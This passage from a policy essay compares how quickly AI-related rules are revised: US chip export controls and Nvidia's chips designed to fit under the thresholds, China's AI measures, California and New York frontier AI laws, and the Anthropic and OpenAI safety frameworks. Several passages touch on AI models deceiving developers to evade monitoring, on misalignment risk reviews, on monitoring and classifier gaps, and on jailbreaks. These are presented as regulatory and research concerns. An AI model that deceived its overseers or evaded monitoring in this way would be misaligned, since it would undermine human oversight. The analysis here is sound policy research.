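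An AI rule can depend on another law's end date. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their most powerful models. The order would have been vulnerable anyway, because the act is one of the national security laws that, according to CNAS, Congress has struggled to renew.

Lawmakers can make expiry less abrupt. Section 702, the law behind a major American surveillance programme, expired in 2026 after Congress had passed extensions as short as ten days. Matishak reports that the programme can continue until March 2027, when its last yearly court certification ends. An AI law could similarly let existing safety duties continue for a year after the end date while barring regulators from adding new ones.

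A legislature could go further and set a default other than expiry. For example, if it failed to renew a list of required tests, the regulator could gain the power to write a new one. Developers that disliked this prospect would then have a reason to help legislators agree on time. But legislators who wanted to avoid a difficult vote could leave the decision to the regulator every time.

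## Strict rules revised often: US chip export controls and China's AI regulations

Some agencies can revise strict rules without waiting for a legislature to act or for the rules to expire. The US Commerce Department uses this power to control exports of AI chips, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) uses it to regulate AI services. Both agencies impose strict rules and act quickly, so they are good cases for examining whether speed still helps when rules are already strict.

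### Rules that take effect before consultation

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence, including many that foreign factories make with American technology. In October 2022 it issued its first broad controls on AI chips for China as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. Some parts applied on 7 October, the day BIS released the text, and the public had until 12 December to respond. BIS (2022) said it did not seek comments first because of the "urgent need" to counter China's actions.

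The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revise export controls quickly. It exempts them from the usual duties to publish a proposal, invite comments and delay the effective date, so BIS can skip these steps without having to show "good cause" as other agencies do. In January 2026, BIS issued a final rule that took effect on publication.

BIS can act even faster by informing a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular product. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, received such a letter in August 2022, about six weeks before the first rule. A letter binds only the company that receives it, and the public may not hear of it until the company tells its investors.

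Issuing rules before consulting on them makes more sense for export controls than for most AI rules. If BIS had published a proposal and waited a year, Chinese companies could have spent that year buying chips. Advance notice would also weaken a ban on publishing model weights, because developers could publish before it took effect. It would do less to weaken a requirement to test models for dangerous abilities, so the chip controls are a poor argument for skipping consultation on such a rule.

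### Chips designed to fit under the thresholds

The 2022 rule required a licence for chips that reached two limits at once, one on processing performance and one on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. The speed of data exchange matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips working together.

BIS now calls the first measure total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. It exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second, which was exactly the limit for the second measure.

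Nvidia had to reduce only one of the two. Its A800 matched the A100's processing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The company unveiled it in November 2022 and said production had begun in the third quarter, according to eeNews Europe, so the August letter seems to have given it a head start. TechHQ's *Nvidia and Chinese chip designers outfox the US chip ban* quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, saying in September 2022 that the limits left "a large space for us" in China. The H800, a similar version of the newer H100, followed in March 2023, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Nvidia has three more AI chips for China, circumventing US bans again*.

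In October 2023, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIS dropped the data-exchange test that Nvidia had designed around. To stop buyers from combining many small chips, BIS added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It set the limit at 5.92, just below the A100's density of 6.04 (4,992 ÷ 826). A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A lower tier, for which exporters had to notify BIS before shipping to China, began at a TPP of 2,400 or a density of 3.2.

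Nvidia announced the H20 the next month. Its TPP is about 2,370 and its density about 2.9, both just below the lower-tier limits. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that published the specifications, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line". The firm had expected the new rule to close "every single loophole conceivable", according to Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia skirts latest US export rules with new GPUs*.

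| Chip | Months from rule to announcement | What Nvidia reduced | Months until BIS restricted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 1 | Data exchange, by a third | 11 |
| H800 | 5 | Mainly data exchange | 7 |
| H20 | 1 | Processing, by 85% compared with the H100 | 17 |

The margin model assumed that capability grows at its own pace, regardless of the rule. Here the regulated company designed its products to the limit, so the safety margin disappeared almost as soon as each version of the rule took effect. If a redesign takes *r* months and the agency revises its rule every *T* months, a legal substitute is available (*T* − *r*)/*T* of the time. With a one-month redesign, shortening the revision cycle from 12 months to six reduces that share only from 92% to 83%.

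The quality of the substitute changed much more. The H800 had the same TPP as the H100, while the H20 had 15% of it. The 2023 revision therefore helped mainly because BIS chose better measures and stricter limits. Still, the H20 has fast memory and is suited to running finished models, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes.

### Revisions that closed gaps and revisions that reversed policy

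| Date | Change | Kind of revision |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the most powerful AI chips going to China | New control |
| October 2023 | Covers the A800 and H800, and adds 43 countries | Closed gaps |
| December 2024 | Covers high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | Closed gaps |
| January 2025 | Diffusion rule sets licensing terms for the whole world | New control |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence for the H20 | Closed a gap |
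| May 2025 | BIS announces it won't enforce the diffusion rule | Reversal |
| August 2025 | BIS approves H20 sales | Reversal |
| January 2026 | BIS considers H200 sales case by case | Reversal |
| November 2026 | Covers remote use of chips, and adds five countries | Closed gaps |

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, which divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 partners needed no licences, most other countries faced caps on total computing power, and BIS would normally refuse applications for China, Russia and North Korea. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would replace the rule.

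BIS had dropped the policy quickly, but it didn't formally repeal the rule for another 18 months. In the meantime, companies were unsure whether parts of the rule that restated earlier guidance still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In August 2026 the chairman of a congressional committee was still asking BIS to make clear that a related rule on chip factories remained in effect (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026).

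Two of the reversals in 2025 resulted from bargaining. BIS told makers of chip-design software they needed licences to sell to China, then withdrew the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. In August it approved H20 sales to China on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. Neither product had become less useful to China's armed forces.

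The January 2026 decision is harder to classify. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 limit. These chips include the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's TPP. BIS quoted its head, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". His argument has some merit, because a fixed limit covers more chips every year as the best ones improve, just as the EU's fixed compute threshold covers more models. Raising the limit can therefore preserve the same American lead.

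But the H200 was still Nvidia's second-best AI chip. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the decision followed a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi and months of lobbying by Huang. The government also collects a 25% import tariff when the chips pass through the United States for testing. Politics and revenue probably explain the timing better than any new evidence about the chips.

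The new permission also had little effect at first. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries came in August, under Chinese import licences (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to late October, then stopped shipping. Around 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, had withheld approval for large imports. China had pursued that goal since well before 2022, but the episode shows that an agency can lift a restriction in a day without restoring the old market.

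BIS was much slower to deal with remote access. A Chinese company that can't import a chip can rent time on one in a foreign data centre. CSET pointed out this gap in its analysis of the October 2023 rule and expected BIS to address it within a year. The diffusion rule partly closed the gap, but it reopened when BIS abandoned that rule. An interim final rule that closed most of it took effect on 19 November 2026, 37 months after BIS issued the 2023 rule.

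Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 760 H200s) to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion to other countries.

### Smuggling, stockpiling and compliance costs

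Estimates of chip smuggling are scarce and old. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* estimated that China had 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips in 2023 and reported that smaller businesses used smugglers. A more recent case involves Megaspeed, a company that reportedly made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some of those chips may have gone to China. If so, diversion on that scale could matter more than all the chips in the earlier estimate, but it remains an allegation.

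Legal stockpiling was at least as important in the early years. Data Center Dynamics reports that Chinese technology companies had ordered more than 100,000 A800s by August 2023, two months before BIS restricted the chip. The Congressional Research Service says that preparing a control takes time and can alert buyers, who then order ahead. In 2020, China's competition authority had also required Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors. Issuing a rule without notice limits advance buying but does not affect chips bought while they were legal.

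The rules are hard to comply with. The October 2023 package ran to more than 400 pages, and the November 2026 rule to 132. When the first controls came out, the law firm ArentFox Schiff expected "total chaos for a while" in *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022). Rhodium Group's *All In* describes an "overnight scramble" for licences by Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, which had factories in China, followed by months of negotiation. CSET notes that chip factories can't automatically check a customer's design against the TPP and density limits. They have to rely on what the customer tells them and investigate suspicious orders, such as chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory.

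The official estimate of the paperwork is hard to take seriously. BIS expected its January 2026 rule to bring 100 more licence applications a year and a total of 28.3 more hours of paperwork, or 17 minutes per application. Yet an applicant has to certify that American customers won't face delays, that sales to China won't exceed half of American sales, and that an independent American laboratory will test every shipment. The application must also include the buyer's security procedures. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warned exporters that even this loosening added compliance burdens and legal risk.

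Nobody has a good official measure of the benefits either. In April 2026, when BIS had been revising the controls for three and a half years, a House committee approved a bill that would make the State Department report on how well they work (AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026)).

### China's successive AI measures

The CAC usually writes a new measure for each kind of AI product instead of amending a general law, and it publishes a draft for comment first.

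| Subject | Draft | In force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 | 6 |
| Synthetic media | January 2022 | January 2023 | 11 |
| Generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |
| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2024 | September 2025 | 12 |
| Humanlike companions | December 2025 | July 2026 | 7 |

The first measure made companies register certain algorithms with the regulator and let users switch off personalised recommendations. The second required labels on realistic synthetic media and consent from people whose faces or voices a user wanted to edit. The 2025 measure set out how to label AI-generated content using visible marks and hidden data in the file.

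On average, these measures took effect eight months after they were drafted. China's generative AI rules took effect eight and a half months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, while the EU's duties for general-purpose models took 32 months. But only the labelling measure substantially refined an earlier one. The others mostly covered new products, so China's record is better evidence of how fast an agency can add rules than of how fast it can correct them.

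The 2026 measures cover services that simulate a human personality to provide "sustained emotional interaction". Providers must remind users to take a break after two hours, detect emotional distress and step in during a crisis, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). They may not encourage addictive use, and users can copy or delete their chat histories. 郭 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, adds that the measures provide for security assessments and algorithm filing, and support testing in a sandbox. Fan Kefeng of a Chinese electronics standards institute told 郭 that officials should keep refining the rules as new risks appear.

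### How the generative AI draft became softer

The CAC published its draft on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and issued the final text 90 days later. Several of the strictest duties had gone:

| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers guarantee its accuracy and objectivity | Providers take effective steps to improve them |
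| Security assessment | Every service, before launch | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Unlawful output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it promptly, correct the model and report it |
| Users' identity | Providers must verify it | No such duty |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan under the measures themselves | Penalties under existing laws |

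The final text also exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so it does not apply to most research. It keeps the draft's central political requirements, including the duty to uphold "core socialist values".

The draft required output to be true and accurate, which no language model could have achieved. Consultation delayed the rules by three months but let the CAC remove this requirement before it bound anyone. Six other agencies, including the state planning commission, joined in issuing the final version. Some of them exist partly to promote industry, which may explain some of the softening, so not every change was necessarily a technical correction.

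Unlike BIS, China's regulators consulted first. Their three-month consultation was short compared with almost any Western rulemaking, but it still caught serious mistakes. An AI regulator that wants fast rules could consult for that long on most subjects and keep the power to act first where notice would defeat the purpose.

### What makes speed possible and what it costs

Neither BIS nor the CAC needs a legislative vote for each new rule. Both also regulate something narrow, such as one class of chip or one kind of chatbot, so they can finish a rule without settling how AI should work in hospitals, schools and banks. Their rules don't have to anticipate everything because both agencies have wide discretion: BIS can decide unclear cases through licences, and the CAC can raise concerns when it assesses a service.

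That discretion makes the rules hard to predict. *中國擬人化AI服務新規上路 防範情感操縱成企業合規新挑戰* (吳, 2026) reports PwC's view that coverage under the 2026 Chinese measures depends on whether users treat the AI as almost human and might come to rely on it emotionally. The measures exclude work assistants and educational tools, but a company can't be sure in advance how users will feel about its product.

ByteDance and Alibaba switched off customised agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps around the day the measures took effect. Users had built tutors and assistants with this feature, as well as companions. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that Doubao cited "product function adjustments", so the link to the measures is inferred, though strongly, from the timing. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users protested about losing their chat histories, according to China Money Network's *China’s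 New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026).

American companies face uncertainty about whether their past deals were legal, as well as about future rules. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS used the November 2026 rule to make "contestable" claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals. Data centres that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies got 90 days to obtain a licence. Companies can plan for a rule that might change, so doubt about deals they can no longer undo is worse than the ordinary uncertainty of frequent revision.

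Accountability suffers too. The 2018 act exempts export controls from most of the judicial review that other agency rules face, and Chinese courts can't strike down measures like the CAC's. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed its November rule, so the agency that enforces the rule did not decide its requirements. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed people, that Kessler pressured staff to speed up H200 approvals.

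The 25% charge on those sales shows how hard such decisions can be to challenge. The 2018 act forbids fees in connection with export licences, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) finds it debatable whether collecting the charge as an import tariff avoids either ban. But the companies that pay have little reason to sue, because the government could refuse their licences if they won. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court, but only to ask for company records.

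A bill in the House, H.R. 6875, would generally forbid licences for certain chips to China unless Congress approved them by law. BIS could still tighten its rules at once, but it would need Congress to loosen them. This makes sense where a mistake is irreversible, since the government can't recall chips that have reached China. But a control BIS imposed in error could last for years, because undoing it would be hard in the same way that repealing other American laws is.

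### Whether companies outpace the rules

The chip controls are strong evidence for sceptics of frequent revision. Companies can design products to fall just below a published threshold, and Nvidia twice announced a legal substitute within about a month of new rules. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800 chips for a language model that became widely known. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, reportedly recalculated its chips' features so that they fell below the 2022 limits.

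Yet each revision removed the easiest way around the rules, leaving only harder ones. In 2022 Nvidia could satisfy BIS by slowing its chip's data exchange, but a year later it had to give up most of the chip's processing performance. Chinese companies that still wanted the best chips then had to smuggle them or rent them abroad, and the November 2026 rule makes renting harder.

Revision can also discourage companies from redesigning chips for China. Rhodium Group read the 2023 rule as a message to chip designers not to bother making products for China, because "the rules will catch up." AMD, Nvidia's main rival, had been considering a version of its chips for China, but the rule ended those plans. A redesign is worthwhile only if the company can sell the chip for long enough to recover the cost, so a shorter expected time on the market should deter some projects.

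This deterrent depends on companies expecting the next revision to be stricter. BIS took 17 months from the H20's announcement to restrict the chip, and approved it again four months later. It later opened the way for exports of a much better chip. A chip designer watching this would reasonably conclude that lobbying might work better than waiting for the rules to settle. The revisions from 2022 to 2024 probably made evasion harder, and the later reversals undid some of that effect. How much the controls have slowed Chinese AI is much less certain.

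Nvidia designed chips that fell just within the US export limits. ByteDance and Alibaba reacted to China's rules on AI companions in the opposite way. Facing a vague duty and a powerful regulator, they withdrew features that the rules may not have covered. A regulator that mainly fears evasion could therefore get more from a broad duty than from rewriting a threshold every year, but users would lose some harmless products.

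## Light AI rules that are easy to rewrite: state laws and company frameworks

BIS and the CAC revise demanding rules quickly. California and New York require much less of frontier model developers. These developers also follow safety frameworks that they write themselves and can change when they like. Anthropic has revised its framework eight times in less than three years, so these frameworks are good evidence on whether quick revision improves or weakens a rule.

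### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is already law but does not apply until 1 January 2027. Both cover companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If training compute doubles every six months, the largest models cross the American threshold about 20 months after the European one.

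The heaviest duties apply only to "large" developers. In California, these are companies with yearly revenues over $500 million, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. New York first defined them by computing power but switched to revenue in March 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Officials can check revenue easily, and it stays meaningful as models grow. But a well-funded company with a dangerous model and no product to sell yet would escape most of the duties.

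| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers publish one and review it at least yearly | Large developers publish one |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can change the requirements | The legislature | The legislature, and a new office with power to write rules |

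California developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an old one. According to Goodwin (2025), the report must include the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe any part that outsiders played. Developers can put all of this in the system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model, so the extra work is probably small.

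### What the states can see and what they cannot stop

California officials receive some information that the public doesn't. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), a large developer must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Companies often use their best models themselves before selling them, so officials could learn of a danger before any customer is exposed to it.

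Incident reports arrive later, because most incidents SB 53 defines involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophe that has already begun. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Neither California nor New York can block a release or order a company to fix a model that the company honestly describes as dangerous. New York's attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to report or for making false statements, but private citizens can't sue under the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. California can also penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue at which a company counts as large.

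A company that finds its framework inconvenient can rewrite it. SB 53 requires the company to publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but not to get the state's consent. Companies also keep their legal documents separate from their more ambitious promises. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it meets SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, while its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. A company that weakened a promise found only in its voluntary document would probably not violate SB 53.

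The think tank Brookings describes California's approach as starting with transparency and building the evidence for later regulation. This shortens what the margin model calls the evidence lag. After officials hear about a problem within 15 days, someone still has to change the rules, and SB 53 does little to speed that up.

### How the states update their laws

California's Department of Technology must begin a yearly review of the law's main definitions by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips. The review covers terms such as "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", so it concerns who must comply more than what they must do. The department can only recommend changes. If the legislature adopted its first recommendations in an ordinary bill in 2027, the new definitions would take effect in January 2028, based on evidence from 2026 that would be at least a year old. If capability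 doubles every six months, it would have grown at least fourfold since that evidence was gathered.

New York may be able to revise its rules faster. The amended act gives the Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A new office within the department will use these powers, and it can also accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports, as Davis Polk notes. That would save companies from reporting the same event twice. Nobody knows yet how quickly the office will work.

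New York has already rewritten the act once, 14 weeks after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. Hochul objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and she made amending it a condition of signing. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the result as a substantial overhaul that closely follows California's law. The amendment kept most of the transparency duties but applied the additional duties to fewer companies. The revision was quick because it had been agreed as part of a political bargain, and it had little to do with new evidence about AI.

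### Company frameworks as voluntary regulation

A company safety framework lists dangerous abilities that a model might develop and describes the safeguards the company will use if it does. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023 and limits the development or deployment of models based on their level of risk, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policies. A company that promises not to train a stronger model without certain protections has a reason to build them quickly.

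Company frameworks work like regulation in some ways, but the company regulates itself. Anthropic can change its framework without the agreement of any outside body. The chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board.

The table draws on OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Fortune report (2025) and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

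| Version | Date | Months since last | Stricter | Looser | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | Sept 2023 | – | First version | | |
| Anthropic 2.0 | Oct 2024 | 13 | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; written reports on safeguards | Full tests every six months, up from three; no fixed list of tests | Frequent testing was rushed, and fixed methods went out of date |
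| Anthropic 2.1 | Mar 2025 | 5.5 | Threshold for helping state weapons programmes | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Dangerous abilities don't come in neat levels |
| Anthropic 2.2 | May 2025 | 1.5 | | Security standard excludes all sophisticated insiders | Theft by a few employees adds little to the main risks |
| Anthropic 3.0 | Feb 2026 | 9 | Regular risk reports; public safety goals | No unconditional promise to stop without adequate safeguards | One company can't keep total risk low alone |
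| Anthropic 3.1 | Apr 2026 | 1 | Little change | Little change | Readers found two passages unclear |
| Anthropic 3.2 | Apr 2026 | 1 | The trust can request outside reviews and must approve reviewers | | None in the changelog |
| Anthropic 3.3 | May 2026 | 1 | Unclear | Unclear | New definition of a weapons threshold tracks the threat better |
| Anthropic 3.4 | July 2026 | 1.5 | Must disclose that it has redacted a report | Narrower research threshold; fewer staff see full reports | Threshold was hard to define; some information is very sensitive |
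| OpenAI 1 (beta) | Dec 2023 | – | First version | | |
| OpenAI 2 | Apr 2025 | 16 | Covers misaligned models used inside the company | High-risk models can be released with safeguards; manipulation left to the terms of service | Sharper focus and clearer guidance |

Five of Anthropic's eight revisions came within about six weeks of the previous version. No legislature in the earlier cases revised a law that often. But the frequency is a poor measure of how responsive the company is to evidence, since some revisions only tidied the wording.

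The table shows a mix of stricter and looser changes rather than a steady weakening of the rules. Until 2025, Anthropic was still adding thresholds while it loosened other parts. Since the start of 2026, all the clearly stricter changes have been to what the company reports and who reviews it, but the most important change to what it may build and release made the rules looser.

### Promises that depend on competitors

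Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of what others do, and with more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations alone.

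An appendix describes when Anthropic will still hold back. The conditions concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic clearly leads and no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
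- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These promises don't cover a close race in which some competitors have weak safeguards, which may be the most likely situation. In that case, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, but it has not promised to. If it goes ahead mainly because rivals make the danger unavoidable, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report, and Anthropic must explain how competitors affected its reasoning.

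OpenAI made a similar allowance earlier. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Before April 2025, it had ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. OpenAI attached conditions to such adjustments, including acknowledging them publicly and checking that they don't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

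Anthropic defends its change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. This is a serious argument, but every other company can make it too. If each developer may relax its safeguards when a rival does, the least careful company can lower the standard for all of them, even if most would prefer to keep it.

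### Correcting impractical promises

The first version of Anthropic's policy shows why a company might need to change its rules quickly. It required comprehensive tests every three months. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round three days late, which had given its teams time to improve the tests. It had also found that frequent testing took time away from improving the methods, and it extended the interval to six months. A regulator would not normally relax a testing schedule after a company missed a deadline, but a legislature might have kept the bad interval for years.

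Version 1.0 also called for a sixfold buffer in scaling between current models and the dangerous level, an explicit safety margin like the one in the margin model. Anthropic dropped the number because its tests could not reliably predict how much further a model could scale before it became dangerous. Anthropic was right that a margin that can't be measured gives false comfort, but the danger the buffer was meant to cover remained, and informal forecasts replaced the buffer.

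Version 3.1 of Anthropic's framework is the clearest case for speed. Readers pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier to reach than doubling the improvement in AI itself. Anthropic clarified the threshold 37 days after publishing version 3.0. A similar ambiguity in the AI Act would probably have needed Commission guidelines.

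*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, and that the new risk reports are valuable. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of one of these reports, which runs to 186 pages, notes that Anthropic disclosed an embarrassing 11-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous requests. The company also raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

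### Weakening promises when they begin to bind

A promise matters most when it stops a company from doing what it otherwise would, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to rewrite it. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before first activating it, for Claude Opus 4. The change excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to protect against, where the earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

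Anthropic argued that the weapons risk came from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft by an employee. The argument may be correct, but outsiders had almost no time to challenge it before the standard applied, and the change made it easier for Anthropic to comply.

OpenAI's revision invites the same suspicion, because it let the company release a wider range of models as its models became more capable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, found the new structure clearer and welcomed its coverage of misalignment inside the company. It also objected that the framework wasn't "much of a commitment", because it rarely specified how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

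GovAI worries that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own promises. A company's revisions can therefore affect other companies' models too, especially when rivals have clauses that let them follow. A public agency's revisions can also mostly loosen its rules, as BIS's did in 2025. But an agency has some reason to tighten a failing rule, whereas a company that tightens its own rules bears the whole burden and shares the safety benefit with everyone else.

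Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem and promises to avoid making its safety goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. But its procedure offers little protection, because it only has to publish a new version by the day that version takes effect. A better procedure would let a company tighten its framework at once but loosen it only after, say, three months' public notice. This would occasionally keep a useless requirement in place for a few months. That seems acceptable, since few impractical tests do much harm in that time, while weakening a safeguard might do harm immediately.

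### Outside checks on Anthropic's reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

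If limited capability is the main reason the risk is low, the conclusion could go out of date with the next model. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues also relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after receiving its comments. Allowing such a critical review to be published counts in Anthropic's favour, but a company with a worse result could have suppressed it under the same terms.

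A second dispute concerns the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if it observes AI doubling the pace of progress or expects it to do so. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would produce two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

On 8 July, Anthropic narrowed this threshold to exclude steady or slowing progress, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI tools kept it constant, the threshold would not be met, although the pace would be twice what it would have been without those tools.

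The cut-off date for the August risk report fell a week after that change. In the report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. In the policy's example, that would be a 76-fold gain instead of 81-fold. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was harsher, concluding that the previous edition, from February, did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

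Anthropic then announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, so the July revision did not let it avoid the threshold for long. But it made the announcement in an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing, and Zinner found no separate statement on the company's news or policy pages. Anthropic had admitted in an earlier amendment that it had failed in the past to notice a significant acceleration until after it happened. Securities law, which punishes companies for misleading investors, may have done more than any AI rule to make these facts public.

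The announcement also had less effect than it would have had a year earlier. The 2025 policy required safeguards once a model crossed a research threshold. Under the current policy, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects and close monitoring of its internal AI work, but only recommends that the industry protect against the most capable states. Outside review is mandatory when a significantly redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic does not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has crossed it, so it is unclear when the review requirement will begin to apply.

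### What a six-week delay achieves

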